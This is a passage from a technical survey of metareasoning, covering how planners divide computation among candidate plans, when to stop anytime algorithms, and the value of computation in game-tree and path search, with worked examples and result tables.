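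In this model, each candidate plan has a probability M(t) of being complete after t units of computation, and a deadline that may be uncertain. The planner tries to maximize the chance that at least one plan is ready in time. If the deadlines are certain, the chance that every plan fails is the product of the plans' values of 1 − M(t). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the planner can use −ln(1 − M(t)) as each plan's performance profile. If these profiles have diminishing returns, scheduling backwards from the last deadline is again optimal.

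A plan usually has almost no chance of being complete until the planner has worked on it for some minimum time. Shperberg and colleagues proved that dividing time among such plans is NP-hard, even with known deadlines. They therefore proposed a greedy rule, under which the planner works next on the plan that reduces the logarithm of the failure probability most per unit of time. Suppose that one plan has an 80% chance of success after five minutes of work and another has a 50% chance after two. The rates are −ln(0.2)/5 = 0.32 and −ln(0.5)/2 = 0.35, so the planner starts with the second.

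They tested the rule in 32 simulated settings, with 2, 5, 10 or 100 candidate plans and deadlines that were either known or uncertain. They drew the planning times from four families of probability distributions, one of which was based on data they collected from a real planner working on problems from a robot logistics competition. They ran each method 500 times in each setting and counted how often it produced a plan in time.

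| Method | Known deadlines | Uncertain deadlines | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| Backward scheduling | 78% | 41% | 60% |
| Most promising plan first | 58% | 45% | 52% |
| Random choice | 35% | 41% | 38% |
| Equal turns | 33% | 39% | 36% |

Backward scheduling did well in the conditions where the theory predicted it would. With known deadlines, diminishing returns and 100 plans, it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 81% for the greedy rule. Taking equal turns did worst when there were many plans and each needed substantial work. With 100 plans and normally distributed planning times, taking equal turns never succeeded, while the greedy rule always succeeded if the deadlines were known.

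Shperberg and colleagues could calculate the best possible policy in only six settings, all with two plans. The greedy rule scored 3 to 7 percentage points below the best possible policy. The researchers tried several parameter settings for the greedy rule and for backward scheduling and reported only the best results, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they are. The greedy rule originally included a bonus for plans with early deadlines, but it did best with the bonus set to zero.

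Robots also need time to carry out a plan, and may not know how much until they have worked out the movements. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for plans with several steps. Its method estimates the chance of both planning and executing each candidate before the deadline. It works on the best candidate for one unit of time, updates its estimates and chooses again.

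In 100 simulated runs of each task, the new method found a way through a set of offices 48% of the time and fetched objects in a kitchen 53% of the time. Taking equal turns never succeeded. Choosing the plan with the shortest average time succeeded 43% and 48% of the time, and the differences from the new method are within the margin of error. But in a small test problem where some plans could never be completed, this rule succeeded only 34% of the time, compared with 70% for the new method.

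Sung and colleagues also tried a more thorough scheduler, which simulated many possible futures before each choice. It did best on the small test problems but reached only 25% in the offices and 15% in the kitchens. It computed for an average of 21 seconds in the offices and 45 seconds in the kitchens, which was still too little to find good schedules in these larger problems.

### Acting before the plan is complete

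Sometimes there isn't enough time to finish any plan before the first action is due. A robot cooking dinner may need to put water on to boil before it has planned the rest of the meal. Acting early leaves more time to plan the later steps, but the robot can't undo the action and must discard every plan that starts differently. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) describes the choice of whether to act early mathematically, and *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that makes it.

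The planner of Coles and colleagues starts acting before its plan is complete only if this raises its estimated chance of success by more than a set threshold and it has explored enough of the plans that begin with that action. When the simulated processor was slow, it solved more of the robot logistics problems than a planner that always finished its plan first, but the advantage shrank as the processor got faster. When Coles and colleagues removed most of the exploration requirement, the planner that always finished first did better at high processor speeds.

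Two projects from 2026 instead train a system to choose how long to plan at each decision. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) used games that continue while the program is planning. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a small neural network chose between one and four frames of planning, and a fast policy supplied moves in the meantime. Every choice used the same average amount of search per frame, so only the timing of the search differed. With the network choosing, the program scored 2,370 in Pac-Man, compared with 2,149 for the best fixed planning time. In Tetris the scores were 45.6 and 27.6.

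The policy planned briefly when a Pac-Man ghost was close and longer when it was far away. In Tetris it reacted quickly on nearly empty boards and planned longer on crowded ones. Muppidi and colleagues also tested timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, in which a player divides one time budget among all the moves. The learned policy again beat every fixed amount of search per move, and it used deep searches more often when the clock allowed more time. The method requires an accurate simulator, which a robot in a real building doesn't have.

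Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, applied a similar idea to robots that plan while moving. The longer a robot spends computing its next plan, the longer it has to follow its current one without correcting it. Among fixed planning times, five control steps gave the highest success rate over 300 navigation episodes, but a single step gave the highest total reward. A policy that chose the planning time for each new plan beat every fixed time on both measures.

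## Deciding when to stop and act

Even a robot with only one part to classify, and so nothing to schedule, must decide when to stop thinking. If waiting does no harm before a known deadline, it should use all the time it has. Often, though, each second of thought has a drawback, such as using energy or delaying other work. The robot should then stop once the harm from another second would outweigh the benefit.

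### The marginal rule

Suppose that the quality of the robot's answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−0.5t) and that each second costs 0.1. The net value of stopping at time t is

1 − e^(−0.5t) − 0.1t

Quality grows at 0.5 × e^(−0.5t) per second. The robot should stop when this rate has fallen to 0.1, at t = 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2 seconds. The answer then has a quality of 0.8, and subtracting 0.32 for the time used leaves a net value of about 0.48.

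A program can apply the same rule one step at a time. The first four seconds add 0.39, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.09 to the quality. Only the fourth adds less than 0.1, so the program stops after three seconds, with almost the same net value. Computing for longer can be worthwhile when progress is slower but the time penalty is lower. *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning* (Greenwald and Zilberstein, 2003) uses the profile 1 − e^(−0.2t) with a penalty of 0.02 per second. The best stopping time is then 11.5 seconds, and the net value is 0.67.

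To use the rule, the robot must know the profile and how much value is lost per second. In the first example, moderate errors in the speed of progress do little harm. If quality really improves half as fast as the designer thought, stopping at 3.2 seconds loses less than 0.01 compared with stopping at the best time. If it improves twice as fast, the loss is about 0.03. An error in the value lost per second does more harm. If the true figure is 0.2, the robot should stop after 1.8 seconds, for a net value of 0.23, but it stops at 3.2 seconds and gets only 0.16.

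Misjudging the shape of the profile can lose much more value. The step-by-step rule stops at the first peak in net value, which is the highest peak if returns diminish and the loss from each further step of delay doesn't shrink. But like Dean and Boddy's slice-by-slice rule, it might never start a one-shot program, which gives no result until it finishes.

### When progress varies between runs

So far the robot could have chosen its stopping time before it began. Greenwald and Zilberstein note that a time fixed in advance is optimal if the profile is certain and the utility is predictable. A fixed time can do badly if some runs progress much faster than others.

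The earlier search jumps from no answer to a good one. Suppose that answer is perfect and that, until the search finds it, the chance of finding it in the next instant is constant, at a rate of 0.5 per second. The average quality over many runs is then 1 − e^(−0.5t), the same profile as in the first example. A designer who sees only this average will fix the stopping time at 3.2 seconds, for an average net value of 0.48. By then, 20% of the runs still have no answer, and the others have been waiting since they found theirs.

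A robot that watches the search can stop as soon as the answer appears. This takes two seconds on average, so the net value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If there is no answer yet, searching for another second is always worthwhile, because the search gains an average of 0.5 per second and the delay subtracts only 0.1. If every run followed the smooth curve instead, watching the search would not increase the net value.

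### Monitoring as a decision process

Designers of early monitoring systems often relied on trial and error. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, observed that the designers of the Phoenix planner wrote its rules for predicting missed deadlines by hand and adjusted them until they worked. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, showed how to calculate the best rule instead.

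Their model is a Markov decision process in which each state pairs a quality level q with an elapsed time t. The robot can stop and earn the utility U(q, t), or continue for another time step Δt. The transition probability Pr(q′ | q, Δt) is the chance that the quality goes from q to q′ during that step. Designers measure these probabilities on sample problems, as they do an ordinary profile.

A simple way to use the model is to compare stopping now with stopping after exactly one more step. The result is a myopic estimate of the value of computation:

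Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × U(q′, t + Δt) − U(q, t)

The robot continues as long as the estimated net benefit of one more step of computation is positive. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that this myopic rule is optimal if the estimate takes negligible time to compute and, once zero or negative, stays so at all later times and higher qualities. The second condition holds if the expected gain from another step never rises as quality improves and the loss from the delay never falls as time passes.

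If these conditions fail, the robot has to take its later choices into account. Let V(q, t) be the value of being in a state and choosing well from then on:

V(q, t) = max of [ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × V(q′, t + Δt) ]

Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards from the last time step, where the values are known because the robot has to stop. Those values are used to calculate the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The work grows with the number of time steps and with the square of the number of quality levels. It is all done before the robot starts, so while the algorithm is running the robot only has to look up its current state in a table.

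For example, suppose an answer can have a quality of 0.40, 0.45 or 0.90. Each second of computation has an 80% chance of raising the quality one level and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each second also lowers the payoff by 0.1, and the robot can run the algorithm for at most three seconds. The table gives the best choice and its value in every state the robot can reach from a quality of 0.40.

| Current quality | At the start | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
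|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | – | – | Stop, 0.70 | Stop, 0.60 |
| 0.45 | – | Continue, 0.66 | Continue, 0.51 | Stop, 0.15 |
| 0.40 | Continue, 0.62 | Continue, 0.45 | Stop, 0.20 | Stop, 0.10 |

The myopic rule stops at once, with a value of 0.40, because the first second adds only 0.04 on average. In the full calculation, continuing is worth 0.62, because the small first improvement makes the large second one possible. After two seconds without any improvement, the robot should stop, because it no longer has time for both improvements.

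### When looking is expensive

Checking the quality of an answer may take time, so Hansen and Zilberstein subtracted a fixed amount of utility, C, for each check. The robot now decides together how much longer to run the algorithm and whether to check the answer after that or act on it without checking. The value of acting without checking is the expected utility at that later time, and the value of checking is the expected value of the state the robot finds, minus C. Dynamic programming finds the best combination of the two decisions for every state.

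In the example, looking after one second is useless because the robot will continue whatever it sees. If it looks at all, its best plan is to run for two seconds first. If it then sees 0.90 or 0.40, it stops. If it sees 0.45, it runs for one more second and acts without looking again. This plan is worth 0.62 − C, where C is the value lost by looking. Running for the full three seconds without looking is worth 0.55, so the robot should look once if C is less than about 0.07, and otherwise not at all.

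Greenwald and Zilberstein show a policy of this kind for the traveling salesman problem, in which a program looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The program starts with a poor route and improves it for up to 11 time steps. Route quality ranges from 0 to 5. The policy is to run for five steps and then look:

| Quality after five steps | What the program does next |
|---|---|
| 5 | Stops |
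| 3 or 4 | Runs for one more step and looks again |
| 2 | Runs for three more steps and looks again |
| 1 | Runs for four more steps and looks again |
| 0 | Runs for the remaining six steps and stops without looking |

Checking the current route is useful only if the result might change what the program does. The program checks a good route often because it may soon be good enough to stop with. A very bad route will probably need all the remaining time, so frequent checks are less useful.

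These policies are optimal only if the model is right, which requires that future progress depend only on the current quality and that the robot can observe this quality. It can be hard to meet both conditions at once. The length of a route is easy to observe but is a poor predictor of progress, because the shortest route may be 100 miles long in one problem and 250 in another. The ratio of the current length to the shortest possible length is a better predictor, but the robot can't calculate it without solving the problem, so designers often use a bound on the error instead. Measuring the transition probabilities also takes a lot of work. Hansen and Zilberstein generated and solved a thousand random problems to measure them for routes through just 12 cities.

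### Reflection or action in intensive care

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, had earlier asked how a program could make this choice with much less information about its own progress. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator quickly, because delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she isn't, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. A program calculating the probability of respiratory failure from a belief network has to decide whether to recommend a treatment now or finish the calculation.

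The doctor should use the ventilator if the probability of failure is above a threshold p*, at which using it and not using it have equal expected utility. The program hasn't finished calculating this probability, but it has an upper and a lower bound. Without further information, it treats every value between the bounds as equally likely and acts on the midpoint. It also has a rough estimate of how fast the bounds converge, so it can consider everywhere the narrower interval might lie after more computation and calculate how often the new midpoint would fall on the other side of p*.

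Suppose that using the ventilator has a utility of 60 whether or not the patient needs it. Withholding it has a utility of 100 if she is well and 0 if she is in respiratory failure, so p* is 0.4. The bounds are 0.2 and 0.8, and the gap between them halves every 36 seconds. Their midpoint, 0.5, is above p*, so the program would recommend the ventilator if it had to act now. For simplicity, assume that each second of delay reduces utility by 0.02.

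| Further computation | Expected gain in the decision | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 s | 0.42 | 0.72 | −0.30 |
| 72 s | 1.74 | 1.44 | 0.30 |
| 108 s | 2.51 | 2.16 | 0.35 |
| 144 s | 2.92 | 2.88 | 0.04 |

A complete calculation with no delay would gain 3.33, the value of perfect computation. The first 36 seconds of computation gain less than the delay loses, because a slightly narrower interval seldom moves the midpoint below 0.4. A program that evaluated only that step would act immediately and miss the gain from a longer run. Hansen and Zilberstein mention this problem with bounded conditioning and report that Horvitz suggested looking further ahead to avoid it.

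A constant penalty for delay is simpler than the model of Horvitz and colleagues, in which delay harms only patients in respiratory failure. The longer these patients wait, the less the ventilator helps them, until treating them is no better than not treating them. The threshold p* therefore changes while the program computes.

Horvitz and colleagues tested the method with bounded conditioning on the 37-node intensive-care network. After they entered a single piece of evidence, the gap between the bounds typically halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. In sample cases, the answer moved clear of the decision threshold well before the calculation was complete, and the program could obtain much of the value of perfect computation by stopping early. They called these results preliminary, and the tests covered only a few sample observations and sets of utilities.

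This method needs the utilities of the four outcomes, the utility lost to delay and a rate of convergence, but no table of transition probabilities. If the bounds converge more slowly than expected, the program gets less improvement than predicted for the utility it loses to delay. The method also assumes that all values between the bounds are equally likely. If the true answer usually lies near the upper bound, the program in the example will overestimate the chance that more computation will change its recommendation.

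### Predicting the rest of the run

A profile measured in advance describes a typical run, but the robot has to decide when to stop the current one. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, do not use a measured profile. About ten times a second, their program records the quality of the current answer, fits a curve to all the qualities recorded so far in the run, and extends the curve to predict later quality. A myopic version stops if the next point on the curve has no higher utility than the current answer. A version that looks further ahead stops only if no later point on the curve has higher utility than the current answer.

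Svegliato and colleagues compared both versions with the corresponding methods of Hansen and Zilberstein, which used profiles compiled in advance. They ran each method on 50 traveling salesman problems of each size, from 50 to 90 cities, and measured how much utility it lost compared with stopping at the best possible time. Looking ahead on the fitted curve lost 1.1% to 1.6%, depending on the number of cities, while the compiled policy lost 1.8% to 3.7%. The myopic rules lost 14% to 37% with the fitted curve and 34% to 57% with the compiled profile. Solutions to these problems improve little or not at all at some steps, and a myopic rule tends to stop there.

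The differences were larger for a simulated robot that planned paths with a low risk of hitting obstacles. The table gives the average utility on three maps, where utility accounts for both safety and planning time.

| Map | Fitted curve, looking ahead | Fitted curve, myopic | Compiled profile, looking ahead | Compiled profile, myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 88.4 | 85.6 | 79.1 | 44.1 |
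| First coal mine | 87.9 | 86.7 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| Second coal mine | 86.7 | 84.6 | 70.8 | 65.8 |

Here the path planner had diminishing returns, so the myopic rule, when it used the fitted curve, worked almost as well as looking ahead. Svegliato and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot in the office. The robot stopped planning early and drove through a group of boxes when the penalty for delay was high, but found a path around them when it was low.

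The compiled policies lost even though Hansen and Zilberstein had proved them optimal. The proof assumes that the profile is exact, but Svegliato and colleagues point out that a compiled profile averages over many problems, sorts quality and time into a few coarse levels, and reflects the computer on which it was measured. It can also be wrong if the problems in use differ from the sample. Compiling the profiles and policies took hours even for modest traveling salesman problems.

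The fitted curve needs less preparation, but the designer still has to choose its general shape. Svegliato and colleagues used curves with diminishing returns because their algorithms usually behave that way. They also had to measure quality during the run, and for routes they based the measure on a lower bound on the shortest possible length. On the traveling salesman problems, the largest error in the predicted curve was below 21% at the start of a run and below 7% at the end, so early decisions are the riskiest. The method would fail on the search that jumps from no answer to a perfect one. Until the jump, the program has recorded only zeros, so the best-fitting curve stays at zero. The program would stop immediately and give up an average net value of 0.8.

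### Learning to stop without seeing the quality

Sometimes the robot can't measure the quality of its current answer. A planner for an uncertain environment produces a policy, and calculating that policy's expected cost may take a long time. Many such planners have only a rough estimate of this cost until they finish.

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, train a neural network to choose at each step whether to act on the current plan or continue planning. If it continues, it can also change the planner's settings, for example to get a rough plan sooner. The network receives a few features of the planner's internal state, such as how many states the planner has explored, and a description of the problem. In a simulated car race, this description includes the car's top speed and the chance that it will fail to accelerate.

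During training, the network receives a fixed penalty for every step of planning. When it decides to act, the training program simulates the plan many times to estimate the penalty for carrying it out. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to reduce its total penalty, and the network thereby learns which signs tend to go with a good plan. It therefore doesn't need a measure of the plan's quality when it makes a real decision, and each decision takes very little computation.

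Most of the work now happens during training. Budd and colleagues need a large supply of practice problems similar to the real ones, a simulator that can score the plans, and a cost of computation in the same units as the cost of acting. They also choose the features by hand and assume that these contain everything relevant to the planner's future progress. If two runs have the same feature values but one is about to find a much better plan, the network has to treat them the same way.

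## The expected value of one more computation

A stopping rule is enough for a robot that runs one algorithm whose answer improves with time. A chess program has a harder choice, because it could examine any of thousands of positions next, and most of them have no bearing on which move it should play. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) put a value on each possible search step, so that a program can choose its computations the same way it chooses its moves.

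### Deriving the formula

Suppose that the agent has a default action α, which it would take if it had to act now. The net value of a computation S is the difference between running S first and taking α at once:

V(S) = U(S) − U(α)

In Schut and Wooldridge's derivation, if the agent acts immediately after S, then U(S) is the utility of the action it chooses, α_S, taken after the delay. But one computation often leads to another. In their example, a chief executive considering closing factories runs a rough simulation, then a detailed one if the results are unclear. To value the rough simulation exactly, the executive would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow and weight each by its probability.

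The next step separates the delay from the choice of action. Let U_I(A) be the intrinsic utility of action A, meaning its utility if the agent takes it immediately. Then

U(A after S) = U_I(A) − C(A, S)

where C(A, S) is the utility lost by waiting. If waiting lowers the utility of every action by the same amount, C doesn't depend on A. Computations change nothing outside the agent, so the loss depends only on how long S takes. Writing |S| for this length and TC for the time cost gives

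V(S) = [U_I(α_S) − U_I(α)] − TC(|S|)

The bracketed term is the benefit of the computation. It is zero whenever α_S is the same action as α, so a computation, like the scan of machine parts, is valuable only if it might change what the agent does.

This separation fails if delay harms some actions more than others. After seven of its ten seconds, the robot at the belt can still press a button but no longer has time to grasp the part, so no single function TC can describe the loss from delay for both actions.

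The agent also doesn't know the true utilities. It has estimates, which the computation will revise to u1, …, un, and it will then take the action with the highest new estimate. The expected net value is

E[V(S)] = E[max(u1, …, un)] − E[uα] − TC(|S|)

where uα is the new estimate for the old default. The comparison has to use the new estimate because a computation can bring bad news. Suppose the default looks worth 10 and the runner-up 8, and the computation shows that the default is really worth 5. The agent switches and expects 8, which looks like a loss of 2. But without the computation it would have received 5, so the gain is 3.

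### A worked example

Suppose again that the best action has an estimate of 10 and its rival 8. A computation will revise the rival's estimate, and the agent expects the new figure to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. If the new estimate x is below 10, the agent does what it would have done anyway. If x is above 10, it switches and gains x − 10. The expected gain is

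∫ (x − 10) × p(x) dx, from x = 10 to infinity

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a gap of d between the two estimates, this equals

σ × [φ(d/σ) − (d/σ) × (1 − Φ(d/σ))]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. Here d/σ is 0.667, so the expected gain is 3 × (0.319 − 0.667 × 0.252), or about 0.45. The rival has a 25% chance of overtaking, and it leads by an average of 1.8 when it does.

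The agent should run the computation only if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 0.45. When each second of delay reduces it by 0.1, the computation is worth running if it takes less than about 4.5 seconds.

| Rival's estimate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rival overtakes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 8 | 3 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 8 | 6 | 37% | 1.53 |
| 5 | 3 | 5% | 0.06 |
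| 10 | 3 | 50% | 1.20 |

Studying the default action can be just as useful. If a computation will revise the default's estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the rival's estimate stays at 8, the expected gain is again 0.45, this time because the default's estimate might fall below 8.

The most informative computation is not always the most valuable. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves that a program which always runs the most informative computation can obtain only an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. Suppose an agent must guess whether two statements are true, and loses 0.01 if it gets the first wrong and 1 if it gets the second wrong. The first is equally likely to be true or false, while the second is true with 90% probability. Learning the answer to the first provides 1 bit of information, compared with only 0.47 bits for the second.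 But it reduces the agent's expected loss by only 0.005, compared with 0.1 for the second.

In the other direction, Tuisov proves that a computation can't be worth much if it provides very little information about the facts that determine the loss. If losses range from 0 to 1, for example, 0.03 bits of such information are worth at most about 0.1.

### Making the formula usable

To apply the general formula, an agent would have to predict how all its estimates will change together, over every course that its thinking might take. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem in three ways:

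- **The agent compares single steps and ignores sequences.** With 20 steps to choose from each time, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten steps. Schut and Wooldridge use Russell and Wefald's term "meta-greedy" for algorithms that look only at the next step.
- **The agent values each step as if it will act straight afterwards.** This is the single-step assumption, and it produces a myopic estimate. Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption is "untenable in general," since a step may be useful only in combination with later ones.
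- **Each step changes the estimate of only one action.** The agent then needs a probability distribution for one number instead of a joint distribution for all of them.

With these simplifications, the expected gain from a step is

E[max(m′, M)] − max(m, M)

where m is the current estimate of the action that the step concerns, m′ is its new estimate, and M is the highest estimate among the other actions. Both versions of the worked example are special cases. The formula assumes that m′ equals m on average.

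The distribution of m′ can be estimated from statistics on past computations, as a performance profile can. The program then estimates the net value of every available step. If the highest value is positive, it runs that step and repeats the process. Otherwise, it stops and takes the action that currently looks best.

### MGSS*

Russell and Wefald applied this loop to two-player games in an algorithm called MGSS*, named after the meta-greedy and single-step assumptions. A game program builds a tree of possible continuations, but it can rarely follow them to the end of the game. It therefore scores the last positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is for the program. It then uses a procedure called minimax to work back to the current position, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and its opponent the lowest.

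The standard way to do this was alpha-beta search, which looks at continuations to a fixed depth but skips those that can't affect the result. If one move guarantees the program a score of 10, and the opponent has a reply to another move that holds the program to 7, the program doesn't need to examine any other replies to that second move.

MGSS* expands one position at the edge of the tree at each step, rather than searching to a fixed depth. To expand a position, it generates all the moves from it, evaluates the results and revises the position's score. In the following example, the program has three moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and each expansion would change a position's score by an amount with a standard deviation of 3.

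| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Current score | Expected gain from expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 10 | 0.45 |
| A | Second | 12 | 0.13 |
| B | First | 8 | 0.39 |
| B | Second | 13 | 0 |
| C | First | 8 | 0 |
| C | Second | 9 | 0 |

The opponent would pick the lower score in each pair, so A is worth 10 and the others 8. Expanding the first reply to B might raise B above 10, but not above 13, because the opponent would then choose the second reply. This limit reduces the expected gain from 0.45 to 0.39. Expanding B's second reply is useless, since the opponent can still choose the first, which scores 8. No single expansion can raise C above 9.

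Russell and Wefald call a position irrelevant if no change in its score could change the choice of move. MGSS* can recognize such positions by comparing a few bounds, without calculating any integrals. Here it can ignore half of the positions.

Suppose that each expansion takes time worth 0.2. The program starts by expanding the first reply to A. If that score rises to 11, the gap between A and B widens, and the expected gain from expanding the first reply to B drops to 0.19, so that expansion is no longer worth the time.

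Russell and Wefald tested MGSS* on Othello, a board game in which players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while expanding significantly fewer positions.

### Valuing one reply at a time

MGSS* generates every move from a position at once, so it evaluates all of the opponent's replies to a move even when the first is enough to refute it. To avoid this, *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first presented at a conference in 1990) extends the method to individual replies, in a version called MGSS2.

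MGSS2 needs a value for a position when it has seen only some of the replies. Let Q(x) be the probability that a single reply has a score of x or less. If n replies remain and their scores are independent, the probability that the lowest is x or less is

1 − (1 − Q(x))^n

Suppose a position has ten replies with scores drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the opponent will choose the lowest. If the program has evaluated one reply and found a score of 0, the position's expected value is about −1.5, because at least one of the other nine is almost certain to score lower. If it has evaluated six and the lowest score is −1.7, the chance that any of the remaining four is lower is only 17%. The position's expected value is then about −1.77, so evaluating the last four will probably change little.

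Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta search at two different depths, again giving both sides the same evaluation function. The games began from random positions, and the programs took turns playing black.

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions searched by MGSS2 | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

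MGSS2 searched about a fifth as many positions as the shallow search and about a sixtieth as many as the deep one. The results were preliminary, but a sixtyfold difference is hard to attribute to luck. The wins are weaker evidence, because Russell adjusted the penalty for time at each depth until MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent, and a player would win at least six of eight games against an equal opponent about one time in seven.

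### Finding a path

Russell and Wefald also applied the method to problems with no opponent, such as sliding-tile puzzles and robot navigation. Prasangsit (1999) summarizes this work in *Application to Problem-Solving Search*. The work builds on Richard Korf's algorithm RTA*, in which an agent searches to a preset depth, makes the move that seems to lead to the goal by the shortest path, and searches again from the new position. Russell and Wefald's version, DTA*, has no preset depth and stops searching when no further expansion is worth the time it takes.

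In these problems the estimated cost of a path never exceeds the true cost, and it never falls as the search goes deeper. Searching beyond an alternative move therefore can't make that move look better. More search can change the agent's choice only by raising the estimated cost of the move it currently prefers.

Suppose a robot estimates a cost of 20 for going left and 23 for going right. On the left, the search has reached three points, with estimates of 20, 21 and 25. The robot will switch only if the first two estimates both rise above 23. DTA* first examines the point at 20, whose estimate is less likely to rise that far. If that estimate stays below 23 however far the robot searches, the robot never needs to examine the point at 21.

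*A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) objects that the estimates in DTA* can't obey the standard axioms of probability and utility. The estimates only ever rise, and an agent that expects its estimate of a cost to go up should raise the estimate now.

Tuisov's more recent analysis derives weighted A*, the search that ranks points by g + w × h, from a probability distribution over the true cost. Suppose the search already has a complete path. Exploring a point is useful only if it leads to a cheaper path, so its value is the expected saving. If the cheapest path through each point costs g + w × h plus an error with the same distribution everywhere, the point with the lowest score has the highest expected saving. A weight of 2 then makes sense if the remaining cost tends to be about twice the estimate h. The result assumes that exploring any point takes the same time and reveals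 the whole of the best path through it, although exploring a point usually reveals only its neighbors.

### Why alpha-beta remained the standard

Matches scored by positions searched leave out the time spent choosing those positions. Frank (1994), in *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, reports that the running time of MGSS* grows faster than linearly with the size of its tree, and judges that it was not competitive with alpha-beta on time. As an illustration, a program that rechecked every position in its tree each time it added one would make about 2.9 billion checks to build a tree of 76,371 positions, far more than the 4.6 million positions in the deep alpha-beta search. MGSS2 avoids much of this work by ignoring irrelevant positions, but it still has to save more time than it spends choosing. It would lose its advantage over the shallow search if it took more than about five times as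 long per position.

Alpha-beta also needs very little memory. Frank points out in *Rational partial state-graph search* that it can discard most positions once it has used them, while MGSS* has to keep its tree to decide where to extend it. A faster computer lets alpha-beta search deeper, but it helps MGSS* less, because MGSS* stops once no single expansion could change its move.

Some alpha-beta programs could also search certain lines of play more deeply than others, using rules such as the singular extensions that the team behind the chess machine Deep Thought added. Frank considered such rules ad hoc and hard to apply outside chess, but acknowledged that methods designed for particular games had done better in competition than general ones. In 1997 alpha-beta programs defeated the world champions in chess and Othello.

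Russell had expected the method to be much more effective in Go, where each position allows many more moves. Go programs later turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by simulating many continuations. The usual rule for choosing what to simulate, UCT, favors moves with good results so far and adds a bonus for those seldom tried. Tuisov notes that this bonus does not depend on how far a move's estimate is from the best one. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) reports that two groups of researchers replaced UCT at the root of the tree with a rule based on the value of information, and that this small change could improve results significantly.

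## Choosing a sequence of computations

Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption can make an agent overlook computations that are useful only in combination.

Suppose an agent's current best action is worth 10. Another action is worth 8 plus two unknown terms, each equally likely to be +1.5 or −1.5, and computing either term reduces the agent's utility by 0.05. After learning one term, the agent will estimate the second action's value at 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so no single computation can change the choice, and a myopic agent stops at once. But learning both terms could change it, because the second action is worth 11 if both are +1.5.

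Working backwards from the end gives the best policy:

1. If the agent knows both terms, the rival is worth 11, 8 or 5. The agent takes the rival in the first case and otherwise keeps the action worth 10.
2. If it knows one term and that term is +1.5, stopping gives 10. Learning the other gives 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 = 10.45, so it should continue.
3. If the known term is −1.5, the rival can't be worth more than 8. The agent should stop, for a value of 10.
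4. At the start, learning a term therefore gives 0.5 × 10.45 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 = 10.175.

The best policy gains 0.175 over stopping immediately. Learning both terms regardless of the first one's value would gain only 0.15, because the second computation is useless half the time.

### The metalevel decision process

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, put this kind of problem into a general form. It is a Markov decision process with the following parts:

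- A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far.
- The actions are the computations still available, plus stopping.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible result, given the results so far.
- Each computation has a reward of −c, where c is its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the highest expected utility of any object-level action, given the results so far.

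If μ(i, s) is the expected utility of action i in state s, the value of a state is

V(s) = max of [ max over i of μ(i, s), max over computations of −c + Σ P(e | s) × V(s, e) ]

where e is a possible result of the computation and (s, e) is the state that follows it.

The same model covers other limits on computation. When the agent has a fixed amount of computation instead of a penalty for each step, Tuisov adds the remaining budget to the state. In the two-term example, a budget of one computation is worth nothing, while a budget of two is worth 0.25. When a search must prove its answer, the agent can stop only in states where the proof is complete, and it minimizes the computation needed to reach one.

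Tuisov also distinguishes a computation's myopic value from its dynamic value, which assumes that the agent continues optimally afterwards. The first computation in the example has a myopic value of −0.05 and a dynamic value of 0.175.

### Why choosing simulations is not a bandit problem

UCT, the usual rule for choosing simulations in Monte Carlo tree search, comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to win as much as possible in total. The gambler wins or loses real money on every pull, and so has a reason to keep returning to machines that have paid well.

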